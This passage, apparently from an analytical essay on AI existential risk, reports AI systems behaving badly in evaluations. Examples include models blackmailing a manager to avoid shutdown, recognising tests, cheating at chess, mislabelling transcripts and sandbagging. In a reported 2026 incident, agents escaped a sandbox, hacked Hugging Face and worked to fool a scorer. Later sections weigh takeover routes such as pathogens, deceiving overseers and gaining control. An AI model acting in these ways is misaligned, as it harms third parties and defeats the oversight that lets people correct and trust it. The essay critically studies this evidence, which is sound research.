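Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario pushed the models towards blackmail. Anthropic itself says that it put the models under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach the goal. Language models can also play many characters. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he would behave offstage, and a model's behaviour in a story about an office may not show how it would behave outside the story.

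When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic itself said that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Different choices could raise or lower a model's blackmail rate, so the rate reflects the scenario as well as the model.

A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never blackmailed anyone in this scenario. Anthropic published a possible reason in July 2026, which The Insider reported in *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*. Researchers used a new method to read the network's internal activity and found that patterns for "fake" and "made-up" were active before the model started its answer. When they suppressed those patterns, the model threatened the manager in some runs.

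This partly confirms the critics' complaint, because the model itself registered that the scene looked staged. But it also gives us less reason to trust the good behaviour. (Suppressing patterns in a network may disturb it in other ways, so the results don't tell us how often the model would blackmail a real manager.)

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would blackmail someone in 1 run out of 100 when it took the situation to be real, and never when it took it to be a test. If it never recognised a test, the chance of 500 runs without blackmail would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent, so that result would be strong evidence that we didn't have such a model. If it recognised nine tests out of ten, the chance would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent, and the same result would be very weak evidence.

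In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. More realistic tests would help, but the methods for measuring whether a model has recognised a test are also imperfect.

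Anthropic has blamed blackmail by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, on science fiction in its training data that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. The company says the behaviour stopped after it changed its training methods. If that is right, Opus 4 was copying a familiar character, rather than reasoning as Russell's robot does that it had to stay on to do its job. The manager would be no better off, but we would have less reason to expect blackmail from every system with a goal, and developers could reduce it by changing what a model learns about how AIs behave.

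### Lessons from a chimp

Summerfield and colleagues complain more broadly that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, resembles the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and people were thrilled when she first saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimp, Nim, would one day interpret for other apes in the jungle, later recorded and counted Nim's signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim may have signed almost at random until someone gave him an orange.

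Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in studies of scheming. Many rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, or exaggerate their results. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring service and did the browsing.

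In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just have been bad moves. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this may show only that models follow instructions.

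Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with ape-language research is also an argument from analogy, and it passes Bartha's first test for a limited conclusion: we need controls to tell scheming from obedience or error, just as Terrace's predecessors needed them to tell language from begging. The comparison doesn't show that AI scheming will turn out to be an illusion, as ape language did, and Summerfield and colleagues say they aren't claiming this. AI tests are also easier to check than work with chimps, because another team can rerun a test on the same model with one sentence changed.

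In a 2026 follow-up to *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The mislabelling simulation seems to be the experiment discussed in Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, a sceptical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Models judged identical transcripts positively about 74 per cent of the time when a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3 per cent of the time when a positive judgement would.

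The reviewer had argued that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. He now thinks these models were choosing actions by the consequences they anticipated, which is "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one". The result supports the first premise of the coffee robot argument, that a system selects actions by their expected effects. It doesn't support the idea that models protect themselves, because someone else would have been punished.

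The models might also have taken the warning as a hint about which judgement the researchers wanted. AI judges are easily swayed by how a question is presented. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that a model may detect a violation when it checks one rule but miss it when the same rule is part of a longer list. Researchers could test whether the warning acted as a hint by attaching a trivial consequence instead, such as filing positive transcripts in a different folder. If the judgements still swung by 71 points, the models couldn't have been trying to prevent punishment.

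### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. The break-in was not part of a story written by researchers. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well the models could exploit known software flaws. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattack so that it could measure what the models could do. Agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to exchange messages, and they got onto the internet before breaking into Hugging Face.

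Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

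Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out the answers to submit, but the instructions required them to get those answers by exploiting a particular flaw. They expected a scoring program to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

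Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
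| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of them acted mainly to understand the scorer. But OpenAI wasn't running the check they were trying to get past, and they could have earned full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

Nothing in this suggests hostility. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, which contradicts the statement in Fortune's July report that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Only three to six agents considered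 telling a human, and none did.

Tegmark's dam builder is the closest of the earlier comparisons. The agents had a project, Hugging Face was in the way, and they rarely stopped even though they knew they shouldn't be there. Their interest in login details and infrastructure also looks like the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, even though their final goal was only to pass a test.

The evidence on self-preservation is more mixed. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. We wouldn't expect this from a machine determined to stay on. But the agents recruiting volunteers often looked for those that had little working time left or had already spoiled their chances, so many volunteers had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate, which may explain why they helped one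 another.

We should be cautious about the reasons in the table. The investigators couldn't inspect the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had taken part in the attack. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced it. In one experiment cited by Summerfield and colleagues, models that had used a hint mentioned it only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Still, the agents' actions fit the reasons they gave. The agents spent days building tools to deceive the scorer and showed very little interest in deceiving people.

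OpenAI's own report, from August 2026, gives several causes. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. If an unsolved task is compared with a solved one, the unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the internal model's training, partly because it had earned rewards. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and got a good score. Anthropic reproduced the same kind of accident with its 80 environments.

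Anthropic also had four incidents in 2026, but they are weaker evidence of what a model will do when it knows it is breaking the rules. Anthropic reports that in each one, Claude was working on a cybersecurity test and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A wrong setting had connected it to the real internet, and some of the systems it broke into belonged to real organisations. In some cases, a real website had the same name as the made-up target. Anthropic thinks Claude explained away signs that the systems were real and was reckless about possible damage. But this is a different mistake from knowingly attacking a real system, just as firing a gun after being told it is loaded with blanks is different from firing it knowing that it isn't.

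### From a tendency in tests to the intent of later systems

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into off-limits infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial coding product. So a rate measured in ExploitGym isn't a fixed property of the model. Even a low rate can matter in a widely used model, but we would have to measure that rate on ordinary jobs, most of which are much easier than an impossible hacking task.

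Predicting what later systems will do also requires a reason to think that the same cause will be at work in them. There is reason to think this about overstepping limits. Developers will keep rewarding models for finishing long and difficult tasks, and OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Unless developers get much better at catching the cheating this encourages, it is reasonable to expect some stronger models to overstep their limits when they get stuck, and to do so more skillfully than current models.

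It is much harder to infer that later systems will have a lasting aim of their own, such as gaining power over people. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and we have no evidence that they would have pursued anything else from the company after passing. A system with such a narrow goal can still do great damage if it goes through a hospital's computers to reach that goal. But developers might be able to prevent this just by fixing the task or blocking the route, which wouldn't be enough to stop a system that kept looking for other chances.

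We also don't know how much further the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of the investigation at OpenAI. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one we get.

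Falling rates in later models will also be hard to interpret. If blackmail disappears from the tests, developers may have removed the tendency, or the models may have got better at recognising the tests. Outsiders have had limited means of finding out which. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

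## From superior intelligence to power over humans

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past one company's defences. Taking power from all of humanity would be far harder. People who think a very intelligent AI system could do it often point to what happened to the other apes.

A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but whether gorillas survive now depends mainly on what people do about forests, hunting and national parks. Russell calls the prospect of ending up in their position the gorilla problem, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar case that he calls the second species argument. It goes roughly like this:

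1. People control what happens to gorillas, and gorillas don't control what happens to people.
2. This is because people are more intelligent.
3. We may build AI systems that are more intelligent than we are.
4. So those systems may come to control what happens to us.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) discusses a version of the argument that uses chimpanzees instead of gorillas. He shares much of the worry behind it but calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

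The conclusion of the gorilla analogy is about control, so even if the analogy holds, it doesn't follow that AI would wipe us out. Gorillas are endangered, but they still exist, and some people work hard to protect them.

### What gave humans their power

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Greater intelligence clearly isn't enough to give one species power over another. Human control over other species is also limited. Rats and mosquitoes, for example, are hard to get rid of.

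People can also do surprisingly little with their intelligence without other people. Carlsmith notes that a human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside a creek in the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people had plenty to eat. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but probably didn't prepare it safely. They were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but lacked their knowledge, built up over many generations.

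Human history also suggests that power depends on more than intelligence. Human brains have been about the same size for some 200,000 years. When farming began, roughly 12,000 years ago, there were only a few million people, and now there are more than eight billion, with power stations and nuclear weapons. Better brains can't explain that growth. Writing, trade, large populations and accumulated inventions explain much more of it. Intelligence was still necessary, since no amount of schooling would enable chimpanzees to build a steam engine.

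Perhaps a species' power depends on whether it is clever enough to accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next, as humans are and chimpanzees mostly aren't. If so, an AI system more intelligent than us wouldn't have the same advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees, because we can accumulate knowledge too. A chimpanzee can't work out how to defend the forest with a rifle, but people can learn to use much of what an AI system invents, and they can use other AI systems for defence.

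AI doesn't look much safer if humans owe their power to culture and numbers rather than individual intelligence. A trained language model already has a large share of our accumulated knowledge, and a company can copy the model in minutes, whereas a child needs about twenty years to learn a small part of that knowledge. In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use the word "supernumerosity" for a future in which millions of AI systems, none of them cleverer than a person, run much of the economy and many weapons. If human power came from numbers and cooperation, these systems might become powerful without superintelligence.

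But the copies would have to cooperate with one another against us, and having the same weights doesn't guarantee that. In the OpenAI test, many agents never joined the attack on Hugging Face. Carlsmith also compares AI groups with companies, which can do far more than any one employee but are still limited by human abilities and guided to some extent by human values. A company staffed entirely by AI systems might not be limited or guided in these ways.

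He adds that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times as fast. Signals in optical cables travel about a million times as fast as signals in nerves. These figures suggest that the limits of the human brain aren't limits on intelligence in general. They don't show that a computer thinks ten million times as fast as a person, because one firing of a neuron and one cycle of a chip are different amounts of work.

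Carlsmith gives most weight to another disanalogy, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. He leaves open whether they will control it well enough. This difference affects AI systems' goals more than their capabilities. If gorillas had been able to choose our desires, our intelligence might not have threatened them.

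### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec Empire, which had ruled millions of people, had fallen. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. These conquests are a natural reply to the argument that humanity's large population makes it safe from advanced AI.

The Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs and Incas were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so their victories are not evidence about superior intelligence. They had steel, guns, horses and ships, and they had already conquered islands in the Caribbean. They also had a great deal of help. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. He returned to besiege it with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other places whose people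 hated the Aztecs. Smallpox, brought from Europe, had killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor. The Incas had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

An AI system might find allies as the Spaniards did among the Tlaxcalans, many of whom had good reasons to join them. A government losing a war might give an AI system control of its weapons because the alternative looked worse. The closest parallel to smallpox is an engineered pathogen, which wouldn't harm machines. So allies and disease make the conquests less impressive as feats of a small force, but they don't make the comparison useless.

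A more reassuring difference is that the Aztecs couldn't attack Spain, from which more ships and men kept coming. An AI system runs on computers in buildings that people own, maintain and can enter. The Spaniards could also live on local maize, while a data centre needs electricity and spare parts.

The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez led a force larger than Cortés's to Mexico to arrest him, but Cortés defeated him and took over his men. In 1528 Narváez tried to conquer Florida. About 300 men marched inland, and only four of them reached Mexico City. An estimate of how often small forces win should include the Florida expedition as well as Pizarro's.

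### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon studied the physical obstacles to human extinction for RAND in 2025. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by finding one.

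The RAND team began with nuclear war. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI system launched them all, Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the ways the team thought AI might cause a nuclear launch: a government could build it into the chain of decisions, it could deceive the people in charge with false messages or sensor data, or it could break into the control systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

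Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in two million. A combination of pathogens might come close, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find and kill them too. The team couldn't rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

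The RAND team concluded that speeding up ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the Earth too hot for anyone to live on. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat", though the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

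To carry out any of these plans, an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. In the terms of the power-grid example, if intent is zero, the chance of extinction by these routes is also zero, though a lesser disaster is still possible.

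The need to survive without people is a serious obstacle for present systems. If a pandemic killed most of the people who run power stations, an AI system's computers would stop before it could hunt down the survivors. Better robots would reduce this obstacle. In another paper, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, and a separate RAND exercise uses a scenario in which an AI system controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The four requirements are what a hostile system would have to acquire, so people can monitor how close AI is to meeting each one.

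The study is weaker as a general reassurance because it covers three methods, and an intelligent enemy might combine them or find another. Vermeer's team considers one combination, a pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the places where people had survived. The pathogen could then be much less lethal. They also note that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer thinks it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone but "not absurd" to say that it could.

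### Control before extinction

Critics reply that the study tests the wrong thing, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.013 per cent of the Dutch population of about nine million, and the Dutch army surrendered soon afterwards. An AI system might similarly need only enough force to make further resistance look hopeless. It might need little force if it could spread false beliefs or use stolen money to hire people.

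Once in control, an AI would have plenty of time. It could order people to build the robots and factories it lacked, and get rid of those people centuries later if it still wanted to. So it wouldn't need all four things on the RAND list at once. This is a good objection to treating the difficulty of sudden extinction as proof that we are safe. The objection also fits the gorilla comparison better than the RAND study does, since what gorillas have lost is control.

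Rotterdam offers a conqueror only limited reassurance, however. The Germans had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and had an army there to occupy it. They also lost the country within five years, because they hadn't defeated Britain, the Soviet Union or the United States. An AI system would have unlimited time only if its control were secure everywhere. Suppose people had a 2 per cent chance each year of regaining control, and the system needed 50 years to build everything required to do without them (both figures are invented). Its chance of keeping control for that long would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

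### The checkpoints argument

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, writing about extinction in *Noema* magazine in 2023, think people would have many chances to step in before AI could threaten them. They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. More than 350 million years ago, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. This shows that a species doesn't need superior intelligence to drive others to extinction, but superior intelligence can still help. Humans have driven many species to extinction partly with tools that no other animal could make.

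They argue that when one species kills off another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. They think none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and raw materials, and these systems have no bodies to hunt us with. An AI system would need fully automated mines, ships, power stations, chip factories and data centres to do without us. Robotics advances more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and people could stop at each major step. Until then, a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive, just as we have good reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen.

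AI's dependence on people is a strong argument against early extinction but a much weaker one against loss of control. A dairy farmer depends on cows and still controls them. An AI system that needed people to repair power stations might keep them healthy and working so that it could keep running, and it might stop them from switching it off for the same reason.

Richards and colleagues also consider whether AI could persuade people to build what it needed. They recommend the measures that work against email fraud, such as training people to recognise it and writing software to block it. These measures help, but criminals still fool some people every day, and a hostile system might need to fool only a few.

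*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this kind of reasoning as a formal argument: a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after several checkpoints, people have an opportunity to intervene at each one, and so people are able to prevent the catastrophe. The checkpoints include building the system at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down when it becomes a threat. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice applies to the first checkpoint. If a doomsday computer would be dangerous, he wrote, "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he has since said that AI could pose an existential risk through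 misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at almost everything, including planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software. It could make money on the financial markets, break into military networks and hide copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

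Some of these claims follow too easily from the definition of superintelligence. An AI skilled at trading would make money, but it would have to pay people to build chip factories, and those people might ask questions. Swoboda and colleagues' claim about access is better supported, since OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated test environment although they were far from superintelligent.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and enough of them would have to agree not to build it. The danger may be hard to recognise, because some abilities of large models have surprised their developers, and methods for looking inside a model can give plausible but false explanations. Agreement may be hard to reach too, since no leading developer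 took part when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in a 2023 letter. A company may be readier to interrupt its own work over a specific fault, as Anthropic did when it froze changes to its training environments in 2026, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a more capable model while competitors continue.

Having many checkpoints helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that there are five, and that people have an even chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, the danger gets past all five only 1 time in 32, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the system deceives everyone throughout, so that nobody sees any reason to stop it. The chance of getting past all five becomes

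0.3 + 0.7 × (1/32) = 32 per cent

(These figures are also invented.) Adding five more checkpoints would hardly change the answer, but an independent way of detecting deception would change it a good deal.

### Where each obstacle would stop the argument

The obstacles so far include physical limits, AI's dependence on people, and people's ability to refuse to build it or to shut it down. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a way to see which part of the case for catastrophe each one blocks. They reduce the case to two premises:

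1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Destroying humanity, in their sense, includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a world in which AI systems govern but leave people free in their personal lives. Many outcomes that the RAND study would count as survival therefore count as destruction under this definition.

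The premises can fail in four main ways, which the authors call survival stories. The obstacles fit into them as follows.

| Obstacle | Survival story | Premise it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| AI never gets the abilities it would need | Technical plateau | AI will become extremely powerful |
| People ban the dangerous systems | Cultural plateau | AI will become extremely powerful |
| AI has no reason to destroy us, perhaps because it needs us | Alignment | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity |
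| People detect dangerous systems and disable them | Oversight | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity |

"Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. A highly intelligent system that can't affect the physical world isn't powerful in this sense. So unless intelligence also gives a system the means to affect the physical world, the gorilla argument doesn't establish even the premise that AI will become extremely powerful.

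The authors raise difficulties for each story. They argue against a technical plateau by pointing to rapid recent progress and the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. A ban would require rivals to cooperate even though each has an incentive to keep developing AI. They think an accident might lead to a ban, as the *Hindenburg* disaster helped end the airship industry, but cars remain legal despite killing over a million people a year.

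Their objection to oversight is that small risks add up. If AI had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance over 3,000 years would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This assumes that the risk never falls. If it halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent. They doubt that the risk would fall so steadily, because developers would use each gain in safety to build something more powerful, and safety methods would sometimes lag behind.

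They then estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 10 per cent chance of success gets about a 66 per cent chance of destruction (0.9⁴). With 50 per cent for each story, the risk is about 6 per cent, and with 90 per cent it is one in ten thousand. To get below 1 per cent, someone who gives the stories equal chances must give each a little over 68 per cent. These results vary too much to establish how dangerous AI is, but they show how much confidence a low estimate requires.

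Carlsmith multiplies in the opposite direction, through the steps needed for a catastrophe. His six premises are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
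4. Some of them will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 he put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent. Someone who thought each premise about 60 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would also arrive at about 5 per cent (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The RAND findings and the checkpoints argument bear mainly on the fifth premise. They may make it considerably less likely, but the difficulty of killing the last few thousand people makes little difference, because humans could permanently lose power without going extinct.

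In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replies to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that they haven't shown why powerful AI systems would want to destroy us. The three expect conflict because companies will build AI workers to serve some people at the expense of others. Svarc answers that nation states also promote some people's interests over others' and come into conflict, but we wouldn't conclude from this alone that powerful states will destroy humanity. We would ask for a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of leaders willing to use them.

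On instrumental convergence, Svarc argues, like Thorstad, that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. He says that AI systems would threaten humanity only if they valued power so highly that destroying us was their best option across a wide range of plausible goals. Svarc calls the claim that they would value power this highly Instrumental Power Risk, and says the paper does not defend it.

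When each of the four stories had a 50 per cent chance, the risk was 6.25 per cent. If alignment has a 90 per cent chance and the others stay at 50, the risk falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.25 per cent. Given Svarc's objections, the 90 per cent figure could still be a reasonable opinion, but the objections aren't evidence for it. Such evidence would have to come from what we know about the systems' goals.

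## Judging a threat by capability when intent is unknown

Governments seldom know for certain what their rivals want, so military planners often judge a rival by what it could do. In terms of Singer's formula, they assume the worst about intent and estimate only capability. Some people recommend the same rule for AI, arguing that we should treat a very capable system as a threat because nobody can be sure what it would try to do.

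Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He gives his reasons in the *International Security* policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. An aggressor wants to look peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter attackers. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Even a correct reading of a state's intentions may be out of date as soon as new leaders take over.

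Capability is usually easier to follow than intent, and it changes slowly, since a fleet takes years to build. A government that wrongly distrusts its neighbour can also often relax later, but it may not survive to correct the mistake of wrongly trusting one.

### Belief and precaution

Someone who argues this way may mean that a powerful rival is probably hostile, or that we should prepare in case it is. Rosato's reasoning supports only the policy of preparing. If we can't know a rival's intentions, we have no grounds for saying that they are probably bad.

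Capability by itself is poor evidence of hostility. Britain has several times as many nuclear warheads as North Korea, yet American officials worry far more about North Korea's.

We can learn more from a change in capability. The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in the 1990s that a military build-up can convince others that a state wants more than security. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 states out of 100 are hostile, and that 60 per cent of the hostile states but only 20 per cent of the peaceful ones build up their forces. Then 18 hostile states and 14 peaceful ones build up, so a state that builds up has a 56 per cent chance of being hostile. The inference works only because hostile states are more likely than peaceful ones to arm.

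A precaution can make sense with much less evidence than a first strike would need. Suppose a country thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack, which would do £100 billion of damage. It could fortify the border for £1 billion, which would halve the damage, or strike first for £20 billion, which would remove the danger. With these invented figures, its expected loss is £5 billion if it does nothing, £3.5 billion if it fortifies the border and £20 billion if it strikes first.

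| Policy | Cost | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 5 |
| Fortify the border | 1 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Strike first | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Fortifying is the best choice even though the country is 95 per cent sure that its neighbour won't attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack, fortifying beats doing nothing when 1 + 50*p* is less than 100*p*, which means *p* is above 2 per cent. Striking first is the best choice only when 1 + 50*p* is more than 20, which means *p* is above 38 per cent. A small chance of hostility can therefore justify a modest precaution without justifying a drastic one.

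The country still has to estimate *p*. If the possible loss is human extinction, even a tiny probability may seem to justify almost any expense, and people can imagine many such disasters. Someone who refuses to estimate intent can't say which of them to prepare for.

Preparing can also make an attack more likely. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) describes what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour mistakes this for preparation to attack and arms too, and the first state takes that as proof that it was right to worry. If fortifying the border raised the chance of war from 5 to 8 per cent, the total would be 1 + 0.08 × 50 = 5, no better than doing nothing. Rosato expects such a spiral between the United States and China if China continues to rise.

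### How states have judged one another

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments judge their rivals' intentions. It covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to check whether officials changed their minds when the rival's forces grew or shrank, or when the rival did something costly, such as invading a country. She also checked whether officials gave these events as their reasons.

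Intelligence agencies inferred intentions largely from weapons, but political leaders relied mostly on what they already believed and on their impressions of the people they had met. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of the Soviet Union. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions and kept his old opinion. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan. Several British leaders gave weight to what Hitler told them in private.

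Yarhi-Milo didn't ask who was right, and in all three cases Western democracies were judging dictatorships, so her study can't show which method works best. But her British case shows that counting weapons can lead people to underestimate a threat as well as overestimate it. The Chiefs of Staff thought Germany would go to war only when its forces were ready. In April 1938 they estimated that this wouldn't be before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939.

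Gary Schaub, who taught at the US Air War College, suggests why analysts focus on an adversary's weapons. In *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), a collection of essays on judging an adversary's intent, he complains that the American military's intelligence manual urges analysts to predict intentions but gives them little help. The manual indirectly encourages them to analyse capabilities instead. He says a weapon gives some idea of what its owner might want, but doesn't show under what conditions the owner would use it.

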